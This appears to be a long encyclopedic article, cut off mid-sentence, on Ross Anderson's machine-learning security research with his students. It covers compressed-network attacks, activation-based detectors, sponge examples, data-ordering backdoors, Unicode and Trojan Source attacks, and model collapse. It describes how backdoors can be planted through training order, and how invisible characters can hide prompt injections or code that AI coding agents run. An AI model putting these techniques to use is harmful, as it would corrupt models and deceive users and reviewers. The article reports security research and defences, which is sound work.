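# Ross Anderson's influence on machine learning security through his students and collaborators

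## Anderson, his collaborators and their first machine learning papers, to 2019

Ross Anderson (1956–2024) was a British computer scientist and professor of security engineering at the University of Cambridge and, from 2021, also at the University of Edinburgh. He became known for his work on cash machines, ciphers, smartcards and the economics of security. In his last years he also wrote a series of papers on attacking and defending machine learning systems, with his doctoral students Ilia Shumailov and Nicholas Boucher and with Yiren Zhao, Robert Mullins and Nicolas Papernot. The best known of these papers are about sponge examples (inputs that make a neural network run slower or use more energy), text-encoding attacks and model collapse. The earliest, from 2018 and 2019, were about image classifiers small enough to run on cheap devices.

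Anderson read mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge, worked on security for two banks, and helped design prepayment electricity meters for South Africa. He did not start a doctorate until he was about 35, under Roger Needham, a pioneer of computer security. His first important paper, "Why Cryptosystems Fail" (1993), came out of a lawsuit in which 2,000 customers sued thirteen banks over cash withdrawals they had not made. Anderson served as the customers' expert witness, as Stajano (2025) recounts in *Ross John Anderson*. The problems he found were in everything around the ciphers, not in the ciphers themselves. In an interview with Mori (2024), *Professor Ross Anderson*, he gave the example of banks printing the full account number on receipts, which meant that a thief with a camera trained on the keypad could pick up a discarded receipt and forge the card.

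Anderson worked this way for the rest of his career, collecting examples of failures in payment cards, medical records and electricity meters. He wrote in his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) that engineers learn more from one fallen bridge than from a hundred standing ones. He called his subject security engineering, which he defined as building systems that stay dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. It covers staff, users and procedures as well as technology. It also covers money, because trouble is likely when one person guards a system and another pays when it fails.

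### Ways to attack a machine learning system

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer, such as "stop sign", through layers of arithmetic. Training uses many examples to set the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic. An attacker can interfere during training or when the trained network is in use.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often in ways people do not notice, so that the model gets it wrong. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker computes how the network's error $J$ changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that makes the error grow:

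$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times, or search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. The altered images often transfer, meaning that an image made to defeat one network also defeats another that does the same job.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker interferes with training so that the model learns badly or learns what the attacker wants. The attacker might want a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular sticker on a road sign.

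*Security and Privacy*, a teaching text on machine learning in production, classifies attacks on models by what they damage, as is usual in security. Attacks on confidentiality steal private information. Attacks on integrity, which include adversarial examples, manipulate data or decisions. Attacks on availability take a system down or make it too slow or costly to use. The Cambridge papers up to 2019 are all about integrity.

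### Students, colleagues and outside collaborators

Shumailov was Anderson's doctoral student, and the University of Cambridge's record of his thesis, *On Security of Machine Learning* (2021), lists Anderson as the only adviser. Anderson was also Boucher's only supervisor, according to the university's list of doctorates. Boucher arrived in October 2020, too late for the first papers. The university approved Boucher's thesis on text-encoding attacks, *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024), less than four weeks after Anderson died.

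Zhao and Papernot were Anderson's co-authors but not his students. His CV of September 2023 lists the former research students who had earned doctorates, including Shumailov, and separately the four Cambridge students he was still advising, including Boucher. Neither list includes Zhao or Papernot.

Zhao earned a master's degree at Cambridge in 2017 and a doctorate in 2022, then moved to Imperial College London. His supervisor was very probably Mullins, a computer hardware researcher in Anderson's department. Zhao and Mullins had already written together, without Anderson, about Mayo, a tool for fitting neural networks to hardware, and the group used Mayo in its first security paper. The early papers combined Zhao and Mullins's knowledge of how to make networks small with Shumailov and Anderson's interest in what an attacker could do with the result.

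Papernot, at the University of Toronto, was an outside collaborator with an established reputation. The Cambridge group was citing his papers on transfer between models and on attacking a model without seeing inside it before he wrote anything with Anderson. Shumailov has a member's page at CleverHans, Papernot's laboratory. Their joint publications listed there include the 2021 sponge paper, which they wrote with Anderson, and a paper on deepfakes, written without him.

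Anderson was still taking on students near the end of his life. His home page, which the department has preserved, lists seven students he was advising. Besides Boucher, David Khachaturov and Eleanor Clifford worked on machine learning security. Khachaturov, supervised by Mullins and Anderson, finished a thesis, *Technical and societal implications of machine learning security*, in December 2025.

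### Why machine learning, and why Bosch

Anderson told Mori that Bosch, the German engineering firm, funded Shumailov's doctorate because it wanted to know whether the vision systems in automatic emergency braking were dependable enough for a safety role. The record of Shumailov's thesis lists the Bosch Research Foundation as sponsor, and the foundation appears in the acknowledgements of all three early papers.

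A sponsor's interest only partly explains why Anderson took up a new field in his sixties. He had done so several times before. He once joked to Stajano that he would periodically start afresh by thinking of "Security and X" for a new X; earlier choices had included economics and psychology. He had learned from Needham to look for new areas and leave the crumbs to others, and to run a research group by recruiting the best people and letting them work on what excited them.

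The subject was not entirely new. In his lecture outline *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, Anderson (2021) began with spam filters, fraud engines and the virus writers who kept changing their code to evade scanners. He then asked about machine vision what a security engineer would ask about any other system, such as whether to design for the average case or the worst case, and whether the input needs cleaning first.

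Anderson and Shumailov first studied finished AI products used by customers. They later studied the whole supply chain of an AI system, from how people collect the data to the random numbers used in training.

### Compressed networks

Cameras, phones and cars have little power and memory, so firms compress neural networks before shipping them. Pruning does this by setting the least important weights to zero, and quantisation by storing each number in fewer than the usual 32 bits. In *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2019), first posted in September 2018, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues investigated whether an attack developed on the compressed network would also work on the original, and vice versa.

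The worry was as much commercial as technical. An alarm company might put a compressed network into consumer CCTV cameras. An intelligence agency could buy one, learn how to defeat it, and then try the same attack on government equipment derived from the same full model. Selling the cheaper product could therefore put buyers of the more expensive one at risk.

The group tested LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits with 99.36% accuracy, and CifarNet, which sorts small photographs into ten classes with 85.93% accuracy. They compressed each to varying degrees and ran three repeated-step attacks in three arrangements:

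- on the compressed network itself;
- from the original to the compressed copy;
- from the compressed copy to the original.

They chose attacks that transfer poorly, to find a lower bound. With DeepFool, one of these attacks, only 7% of the altered images carried over between two separately trained copies of LeNet5, and 60% between two copies of CifarNet.

Light pruning gave almost no protection in either direction. Attack images made on a very heavily pruned network failed on the original, but such a network is too inaccurate to ship. The paper's conclusion describes attacks from heavily pruned models as effective, but this looks like a slip, since the results section clearly shows the opposite. Quantisation made no difference above eight bits. At four bits the attacks transferred slightly less well, apparently because four-bit numbers cut off large values, and an attack often depends on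 driving a few values inside the network very high. Zhao and colleagues advised firms not to expect much security from compression.

*Security Analysis and Enhancement of Model Compressed Deep Learning Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2018) appeared that February, before the Cambridge group's paper, and found that attacks succeeded less often as compression increased. The Cambridge group added the question of whether attacks transfer between models. At the end of 2019, a survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), cited only one study of attacks on compressed models, and its description of that study fits the Cambridge group's paper.

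Many other studies followed, with conflicting results. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, found contradictions in the literature. These may arise partly because quantisation hides the gradients on which many attacks rely, making a network appear more robust than it is. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) cites that finding, and fairly objects that the Cambridge group tried only two kinds of compression and a few gradient-based attacks. In a more practical result, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning on Compressed Neural Networks* (2024) that further training on adversarial examples can make a compressed network much more robust. Compression alone is therefore a poor defence, but it need not prevent the use of a better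 one. Research on the relation continued in 2025 with *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*.

### Alarms and keys inside the network

If an attack on one product also works on others, a defender can try to detect it when it arrives. Existing detectors were too demanding to run on a battery-powered device. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018) proposed one that adds only a comparison of numbers to the running network. Anderson traced the idea to the compression work.

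The method relies on activations, the values that a network's internal units produce as an image passes through. The defender first runs the training images through the network and records the largest activation in each layer $l$ for each image. From these the defender picks a threshold $\alpha_l$, for instance a chosen percentile. Then comes a second round of training, with a penalty added to the ordinary loss:

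$$L = L_{SGD} + \lambda \sum_{n} f_t(A_n)$$

The function $f_t$ counts the activations $A_n$ that exceed their thresholds on image $n$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that count. The network learns to perform its task while keeping its activations below the thresholds, which makes higher activations taboo. Normal images rarely cause them but adversarial images often do, so the deployed device raises an alarm whenever any activation exceeds its threshold.

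The Taboo Trap worked well against crude attacks. With false alarms held under 1%, it caught 88% of the successful fast-gradient images on LeNet5 and 92% on the larger ResNet18, at a step size of 0.1. Against DeepFool, which makes much finer changes, it caught between 3% and 14% at the strongest setting. MagNet, a rival detector, caught every DeepFool image on LeNet5 but needed about 20% more computation. Another, SafetyNet, caught 82% to 92% but increased computation more than twentyfold. The Taboo Trap added no multiplications. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledged that repeated-step attacks could break it, and said they aimed to stop low-effort attacks at scale. That aim is reasonable for a doorbell but harder to accept for emergency braking, the problem Bosch had started from.

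The more original part of the proposal came from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a key. A vendor can choose different taboos for different products, and the choice works as a key.

*Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) extended this work, with Xitong Gao of Shenzhen and Cheng-Zhong Xu of Macau joining the four Cambridge researchers. The key now includes a polynomial and a limit, for example $2x^2 + 3x + 5 < 6$, and training pushes every activation $x$ to satisfy the inequality. A detector raises an alarm when an activation does not. A second component, the guard, strengthens some channels of the network and weakens others, using random factors generated from the key. Two devices with different keys should then differ enough internally that an attack on one fails on the other.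 An attacker who owns a device can still defeat it, but the researchers hoped that practising on a home camera, for example, would not help someone attack the one in a bank vault.

The results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The detector worked well against attacks that made large changes to images. On ResNet18, images from one strong attack (Carlini and Wagner's) still cut the second network's accuracy to about 20% or lower, but the detector flagged more than 95% of them. It did poorly against small changes. Fast-gradient images at a step size of 0.05 cut the second network's accuracy to 45%, and the detector flagged fewer than 1% of them. Anderson later overstated these results in his CV, where he wrote that adversarial images would fool only the network they were made for and otherwise raise an alarm.

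Running a keyed network took little extra computation, between 0.6% and 7.5%. Training added more, because each key needs its own training run. Shumailov and colleagues therefore suggested a separate key for each bank and a few dozen for the mass market, as some makers of pay-TV smartcards had done. The keys also had to differ enough, because attacks transferred between networks whose polynomials were too similar.

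An adversarial image also carries traces of the network it came from, so a defender may be able to tell which device the attacker bought. In a trial with four keys and fast-gradient images, when a simple classifier attributed an image to one of the two most distinctive keys, it was right 90% of the time. For two similar keys, it was right about 55% of the time. When several attacks were mixed together, the classifier missed most of the images from the distinctive keys.

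Other groups had related ideas. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) describes a network with a deliberate weak spot, a trapdoor, that draws the attacker's search and leaves a recognisable signature. Detectors of this sort have a poor record against attackers who know how they work. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini broke the basic version of the trapdoor defence, and Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past thirteen other published defences by designing an attack for each. The two Cambridge designs were not among the thirteen, but the original tables already showed their weakness against finer attacks.

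Shumailov argued in his thesis that engineers must accept the limits of machine learning models and make up for them with controls in the larger system. Anderson had made a similar point about cash machines in 1993. Khachaturov's 2025 thesis includes such a control for language models, a lightweight filter that removes malicious endings from prompts without changing the model.

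## Attacks on computation, training order and text, 2020 to early 2024

In June 2020 the group posted its first paper on availability attacks, which make a system slow or costly to run rather than causing wrong outputs. Within a year it had also produced work on attacks that exploit the order of training data and the encoding of text.

### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (2021), the revised version of the 2020 paper, builds on the fact that engineers tune chips and software for the average input. Two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of energy and time to process, and an attacker can search for those that take the most. Daniel Bates of Cambridge joined Shumailov, Zhao, Mullins, Papernot and Anderson on the paper.

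Some inputs take more computation because they need more steps. Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words and pieces of words. The 16-letter word "athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but one typo can turn it into seven. A translation model also produces its output one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the network. A short text that splits into many tokens and triggers a long translation can therefore take far more computation than its length suggests.

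Other inputs make some specialised chips do more work. Many networks replace every negative value inside them with zero, and these chips skip multiplications by zero. An input that produces few zeros makes the chip do multiplications it would normally skip.

The group searched for sponge examples in two ways. A genetic algorithm starts with a pool of random inputs, measures the time or energy that each one takes, keeps the most expensive tenth, and combines and alters them to make the next pool. It can work from response times alone, so an attacker can use it on a remote service. The other method, a standard optimiser called L-BFGS, needs the network's weights. It looks for an input $x$ that makes the activations $a_l$ in all the layers as large as possible:

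$$\max_x \sum_l \lVert a_l(x) \rVert_2$$

The group used L-BFGS only on images, because text cannot change by tiny amounts.

The first version of the paper reported that energy use rose by a factor of 10 to 200. A summary from that month, *Sponge Examples: A New Attack On Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the highest figures for language models as 157 times the power and 70 times the delay. The 2021 version gave a factor of about 30 for both energy and delay, though the increase depended heavily on the task. With 15-character inputs, an English-to-German translator running on a graphics processor used 28 times as much energy on sponge examples as on ordinary text. A model that judges whether a sentence is grammatical used only 11% more at that length, and about twice as much at 50 characters. Random characters also took a lot of energy to process, so an attacker could do some damage without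 searching for sponge examples. Sponge examples made for one translator and used on others, without any knowledge of those models, raised energy use two- to threefold, compared with 41-fold on the original.

On image classifiers, the group measured a rise of only 1–3%, using a simulated chip that skips zeros. Shumailov and colleagues still warned that a sponge example might crash a self-driving car or make a missile lose its target, though their own image results gave little support for this.

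The results were more alarming on a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator. The group knew nothing about the model and could measure only how long it took to reply. In each of four runs with 50-character inputs, the genetic algorithm raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, which suggests that the model had failed to stop generating text. The experiments took about 200,000 queries, which the group paid for and ran at night. The group told Microsoft, and the two then added sponge examples to a catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

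The group proposed a worst-case limit as a defence. Before releasing a model, the developer measures how much time or energy normal inputs take and sets a ceiling, and any input that exceeds it gets an error message. This should protect a phone's battery or a translation service. It does less for a car, where an error message from the vision system is itself a failure, so Shumailov and colleagues said that such systems need a fallback, such as slowing to a stop. Limiting the number of queries is not enough, since a sponge example makes each query use more time or energy.

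Other researchers soon moved the attack to the training stage. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that makes the finished model waste energy on every input. The attacker needs to control only a few updates to the model, which is plausible when a firm outsources training or when many parties train a model together. The attack could cancel almost all the benefit of the specialised hardware, and cleaning up the model may be too expensive for most users. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applied the idea to models that run on users' devices, and *The SkipSponge Attack* (2024) avoided retraining by altering the weights of a finished model. For images, *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks that work about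 as well as the Cambridge ones and need a fraction of the computation.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey of this work, calls the Cambridge paper seminal. The survey covers attacks on language models, object detectors and networks that adjust how much computation they do for each input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) studies spiking neural networks, which pass signals in brief pulses and are meant to save energy.

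The idea now matters most for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed in *OverThink* (2025) that an attacker can plant decoy puzzles in material that such a model reads. The model still answers the user's question correctly, but takes up to 46 times as long because it also works on the puzzles. The attacker can control how much the model writes, as was the case with Azure's translator.

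Official lists now include attacks on availability. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues noted that a draft on machine learning attacks from NIST, the American standards institute, mentioned availability but gave no examples. The 2025 edition of NIST's guide includes energy-latency attacks. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included "model denial of service" in its 2023 top ten for language model applications and widened it to "unbounded consumption" in the 2025 list. The wider term also covers running up a customer's bill, a natural target now that many providers charge by the token.

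### Data-ordering attacks

In April 2021 the group turned to training. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) describes an attack that changes only the order in which a model sees its training examples. Earlier poisoning attacks had added bad examples or changed good ones. Zhao, Papernot and Anderson were among the authors, but Mullins was not.

Anderson's favourite illustration was a credit-scoring model. On his University of Cambridge home page he wrote that you can make such a model sexist by starting its training with ten rich men and ten poor women. All twenty people can be real and the full dataset can be balanced, but the model's first corrections come only from examples in which the men are rich and the women are poor, so it starts by associating men with good credit. The paper's experiments used photographs and news articles, not credit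 data.

The attack works because of how stochastic gradient descent trains a network. The algorithm takes a small batch of examples, works out which change to the weights would reduce the error on that batch, makes a small correction, and goes on to the next batch. A single batch can point in quite the wrong direction. If the batches are random, these errors tend to cancel out, and the attacker's aim is to stop them doing so. Let $g_j$ be the gradient for batch $j$ at the start, meaning how the error on that batch changes with each weight, and let $H_j$ describe how that gradient itself changes as the weights move. With $N$ batches and a step size $\eta$, the weights at the end are approximately

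$$\theta_{\text{end}} \approx \theta_{\text{start}} - \eta\,(g_1 + \dots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

The first sum is the same in any order, so the attacker can influence only the second, which depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it.

Calculating that term directly takes a lot of computation, so the group used a shortcut. The attacker trains a small model on the same stream of data, uses it to estimate how hard each example is, and sorts the examples, for instance from easy to hard. The attacker can reorder whole batches or reorder individual examples, which changes what each batch contains. The group tried four sorting rules on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on AG News, a set of news articles to classify by topic. The table gives the accuracy on new examples, with the range across the four rules.

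| Training order | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91% | 76% | 91% |
| Whole batches rearranged | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Individual examples sorted | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Even the bottom row of the table overstates how well the attacked image models performed. They reached those scores during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting examples, and afterwards did little better than guessing. The table also overstates the effect of rearranging whole batches, which relied on reusing the batches from the first pass. When the training software drew new batches for each pass, this attack lowered scores by at most about three percentage points, though sorting individual photographs still lowered them greatly.

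An attacker can also waste the defender's time with a brief intervention. In one test the group interfered only with the tenth pass through the data, and the model had still not fully recovered 90 passes later.

The most surprising result was a backdoor made from genuine data. Stochastic gradient descent uses only the total correction from a batch and takes no account of which examples produced it. The attacker first calculates the correction $\nabla \hat L(\hat X)$ that a poisoned batch $\hat X$ would cause, for example a batch of pictures with a trigger pattern and false labels. They then look through the real data for a batch $X$ that causes nearly the same correction:

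$$\min_{X} \left\lVert \nabla \hat L(\hat X) - \nabla \hat L(X) \right\rVert$$

The group found that drawing 300 batches at random and taking the closest was enough. The model then learns to respond to a trigger that is absent from its training data.

With access to the model, the attack made it assign about 91% of triggered test images to the attacker's chosen class, against over 99% for ordinary poisoning. Without access, the best figure was 68%. Both figures varied widely with the class chosen. The models stayed about as accurate as clean ones on normal images. These results used a flag-like pattern across the whole image. A pattern of nine white lines did much worse, at 34% with access and 18% without, where chance is 10%. To plant the backdoor, the attacker also has to repeat some examples and leave others out, in addition to changing their order.

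An attacker does not need to know the model or the data in advance, but does need access to part of the system that delivers data to the model, such as the operating system, the disk, the storage network or the code that picks the random samples. An attacker with that access could often corrupt the data instead, so changing the order makes most sense when the defender checks the data carefully but never checks the shuffling. Shumailov and colleagues said that hardly anyone checked the shuffling. They proposed that developers should be able to show where the randomness in their training came from, as designers of cryptographic systems must.

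Anderson and his students also studied attacks on other parts of the supply chain. In *ImpNet* (2022), Eleanor Clifford, Anderson and colleagues showed that an attacker can add a backdoor when software compiles a finished model for a particular device. Checking the data and the trained model does not reveal it. *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards*, by Pranav Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, showed that random number generators can pass the tests long used for cryptographic keys and still be unsafe for some machine learning. A rigged generator can make a model look more robust than it is.

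### Bad Characters

Anderson wrote in his CV that the work on sponge examples led to the attacks on text. In the sponge experiments, the group had slowed machine translation systems by inserting Chinese characters into Russian sentences, which any reader would notice. Boucher worked on changes that readers would not see.

Computers store text as numbers, and Unicode is the standard that says which number stands for which character. It covers more than 150 scripts as well as many characters that control how text appears. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used four kinds of text-encoding attack:

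- characters that take up no space on the screen;
- lookalikes, such as the Latin and Cyrillic letters that both appear as "x";
- control characters that change the order in which text appears, which exist so that people can mix English with Hebrew or Arabic;
- control characters that delete the letter before them.

A person sees the displayed text, while a language model receives the numbers that encode it. If the model does not recognize one of these numbers, it may treat the whole word as unknown or break it into unfamiliar pieces. Reordering attacks make the model read the characters in a different order from the one a person sees. In one example, a sentence asked the reader to send money to account 1234, but the French translation gave the account as 4321.

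The group tested five open models and three commercial ones, from Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face, on tasks that included translation and the detection of abusive language. It made up to five changes to each text, using a search method similar to the genetic algorithm for sponge examples, and had access only to the models' outputs. The search took about seven minutes per sentence on the translation task. One change could seriously harm a model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models. One abuse detector's toxicity score for an insult fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. The changes could also at least double the processing time. Before the group reported the problem to Google, a search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, but the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none.

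Other researchers adopted the method. TextAttack, a toolkit for testing language models, includes it as a ready-made attack. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used it against automated fact-checking, where it often hid the names and main verbs that a claim depended on. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues used similar tricks to control which results appeared for particular searches on Google and Bing.

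Defenders cannot always remove the suspicious characters, because some languages need them. Boucher and colleagues also suggested turning the text into an image and reading it back with optical character recognition, so that the model receives the text as a person would see it. Anderson later wrote that this "doesn't really work that well". In *When Vision Fails* (2023), he, Boucher, Jenny Blessing, Shumailov and Papernot attacked this defence with combining marks, the accents and dots that Unicode can attach to letters, which remain in the image as small specks. People in a user study could still understand the text, but the software misread it. Rendering the text removes invisible characters but leaves the defender with the older problem of adversarial images.

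Today's large language models often handle odd characters better, but this has created a different danger. Attackers can hide prompt injections in characters that a model may be able to read but its user cannot see.

### Trojan Source

Boucher and Anderson then tried the reordering trick on program code in *Trojan Source*, which they made public in November 2021. They showed that a person reading the code can see a different program from the one the compiler turns into working software. Projects such as Linux rely on people reading each proposed change before they accept it.

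Most programming languages ignore comments, which are notes for human readers, and allow almost any character in quoted text. An attacker can put direction-changing characters in either. The compiler skips them, but the editor applies them and displays the line in a different order. In one demonstration, the code appears to take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100, but a command to stop early, which looks like part of a comment, runs first and leaves the balance at 100.

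The attack worked in all twelve languages that Boucher and Anderson tried, including C, Java, Python and Rust. Only Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, had any defence, and it was incomplete. GitHub and most of the popular editors displayed the false version. A related attack, which used two functions whose names look the same but contain different letters, worked in ten of the languages, although Rust's compiler gave a warning. TechTarget's *Trojan Source bugs enable 'invisible' source code poisoning* reported that the two flaws received separate entries in the public register of vulnerabilities.

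The main fix is simple: a compiler can reject any comment or quoted text that changes the text direction without changing it back, which still allows legitimate Hebrew or Arabic. Editors and code websites can show the hidden characters or warn about them. Getting the industry to make these changes was harder. Boucher and Anderson negotiated 99 days of secrecy so that suppliers could prepare, and described what happened in *Talking Trojan* (2022). The nineteen suppliers they told first all confirmed receiving the report, but only nine committed to a fix. Eleven offered rewards for reporting flaws, and five of these paid, on average about $2,200.

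On the day of the announcement, Rust released a compiler that rejected such code. GitHub and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code added warnings, and the widely used GCC compiler has warned about unbalanced direction changes since version 12. Others, including the developers of Go, argued that editors and code-checking tools should handle the problem instead of compilers. When the final version of the paper appeared in 2023, none of the languages had changed its formal specification. *Talking Trojan* also compares this disclosure with the one for Bad Characters, and researchers on disclosure still use it, for example in *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification* (2025).

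Criminals have since used invisible characters on a large scale. In October 2025 the security firm Koi found GlassWorm, a self-spreading program hidden in code-editor extensions that users had downloaded about 35,800 times. In March 2026 another firm, Aikido, reported the same technique in some 150 projects on GitHub. In these attacks the invisible characters encode the malicious program itself, which a few visible lines of code then decode and run, whereas Trojan Source used them to reorder code on screen. A tool that checks only for direction changes will therefore miss the newer attacks.

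AI coding agents, which write code and run commands for their users, also make the original Trojan Source attack relevant again. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists it among the threats to these agents, because the command a user sees and approves may not be the one that runs.

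## Model collapse, from the 2023 preprint to the present debate

In May 2023 Anderson and his collaborators posted *The Curse of Recursion*, a paper about how language models can degrade without an attacker. Developers train these models on text from the web, and a growing share of that text now comes from earlier language models. Models trained on this output may first lose rare cases and later lose quality. The paper introduced the term "model collapse" for this effect.

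The authors were Shumailov, Zakhar Shumaylov, Zhao, Yarin Gal of Oxford, Papernot and Anderson. Nature received a version in October 2023, accepted it in May 2024 and published it online that July. Anderson had died in March, while the paper was under review. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is dedicated to his memory and lists each author's contribution. Shumailov and Shumaylov proposed and developed the idea, led the research and the mathematics, and built the experiments on simple models. Shumailov and Zhao developed the language model experiments. Anderson, Papernot and Gal supervised and guided the project, and all six helped to write the paper. The idea was therefore not Anderson's, though he did much to publicise it.

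Anderson explained the result in *Will GPT models choke on their own exhaust?*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. If you train a music model on Mozart, he wrote, you get something like Mozart without the sparkle, which he called Salieri. He then asked what the fifth or sixth generation would sound like if each model learned from the one before. The group first called the effect "model dementia", but changed the name after a colleague whose father had suffered from dementia objected. They asked Bard, Google's chatbot, for a new title, and *The Curse of Recursion* was one of its five suggestions.

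### Attack, accident or pollution

The question of model collapse followed from the group's earlier work on how training data can go wrong. Shumailov and colleagues compared AI text online with the output of content farms and troll farms, which had long published material to mislead search engines and social networks. Google responded by ranking farmed articles lower, and DuckDuckGo removed them. Language models let anyone produce such material automatically and on a much larger scale.

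AI text on the web is best described as pollution, because most people who publish it are not trying to poison anyone's model. Anderson compared it to plastic in the oceans and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, writing on Light Blue Touchpaper that "we're about to fill the Internet with blah". People who publish AI text get the benefit, while the harm falls on whoever next collects data from the web. Anderson had long studied this kind of mismatch in security. His definition of security engineering also covered error and mischance, so it included problems without an attacker. It would be poisoning if an attacker flooded the web with bad text on purpose.

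Anderson expected the pollution of the web by model-generated text to favour firms that had already copied the web or that controlled large services where people type their own words. He noted that AI startups were already "hammering the Internet Archive for training data". The Nature paper calls this a first mover advantage and suggests that AI developers share information about which text came from their models.

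### How the errors build up

A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Developers estimate those probabilities from examples, and Shumailov and colleagues describe three ways in which the estimate goes wrong:

- The sample is finite, so rare cases may be missing from it.
- The model has limits. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, for instance, gives a high probability to the empty space between them.
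- Training is imperfect, and can leave a bias even with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it.

When a model's output becomes the next model's training data, the next model learns these errors along with everything else and adds its own. Sampling is the main source of error, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose that 1% of a collection of texts belong to some rare category, and that the next model sees 100 texts drawn at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the category is

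$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or about 37%. A model that simply copies the frequencies in its sample then gives the category a probability of zero. It never produces an example, so no later model can learn the category again. If the category survives, it faces the same risk in the next round. Eventually only one category is left, and the chance that it is any particular one equals that category's original share. The 1% category therefore has a 99% chance of disappearing in the end. Real language models can produce things they have not seen, so they do not lose rare cases quite so absolutely.

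The paper also proves a result for a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, in any number of dimensions. Fit one to some data by estimating its mean and spread, draw a fixed number of new points from it, fit another curve to those points, and repeat. Let $\mu_n$ be the mean and $\Sigma_n$ the spread (strictly, the covariance) after $n$ rounds. Then, as $n$ grows,

$$\Sigma_n \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_n, \Sigma_n),\, \mathcal{D}_0\big)\right] \to \infty$$

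where $W_2$ measures the distance between the fitted curve and the original data $\mathcal{D}_0$. The curve shrinks to a single point with probability 1. Its expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit, because each fit moves the mean by a random amount and nothing pulls it back. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that the spread vanishes after roughly as many rounds as there are points in each sample. With 100 points a round, that is about 100 rounds.

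### The language model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned the already trained model, meaning they trained it further, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the collection, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations after the model trained on real text. They ran the whole experiment five times.

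They measured performance by perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 on the Wikipedia text before fine-tuning and 34 after. When later generations trained on no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly. But those models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

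The text got much worse over successive generations of models. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the model trained on real data continued writing about churches, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The group had seen in its work on sponge examples that language models often repeat text, so it tried penalising repetition. This roughly doubled perplexity, and the models still collapsed.

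Anderson wrote in his post that text becomes garbage within a few generations. The samples support this claim better than the perplexity figures do, since even the worst models predicted the Wikipedia text far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. The models generated their text with beam search, which may have sped up the loss of rare cases because it looks for highly probable continuations and tends to leave out unusual ones. The group did not train any language model from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

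### Replacing or accumulating data

The main objection is that human-written text remains on the web when new models come out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, posted in April 2024 in response to the preprint and similar work, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of using synthetic (model-generated) data. In one, each model's output replaces all earlier data. In the other, it is added to the original data and the output of earlier models.

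They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when stories accumulated. Because accumulation also meant more training data, the group tried replacing the old stories with an equally large set of new ones. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which showed that keeping the original data helped in itself.

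Their theory uses linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and an output. Suppose there are $d$ inputs, $T$ examples per round and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $n$ rounds the expected error is

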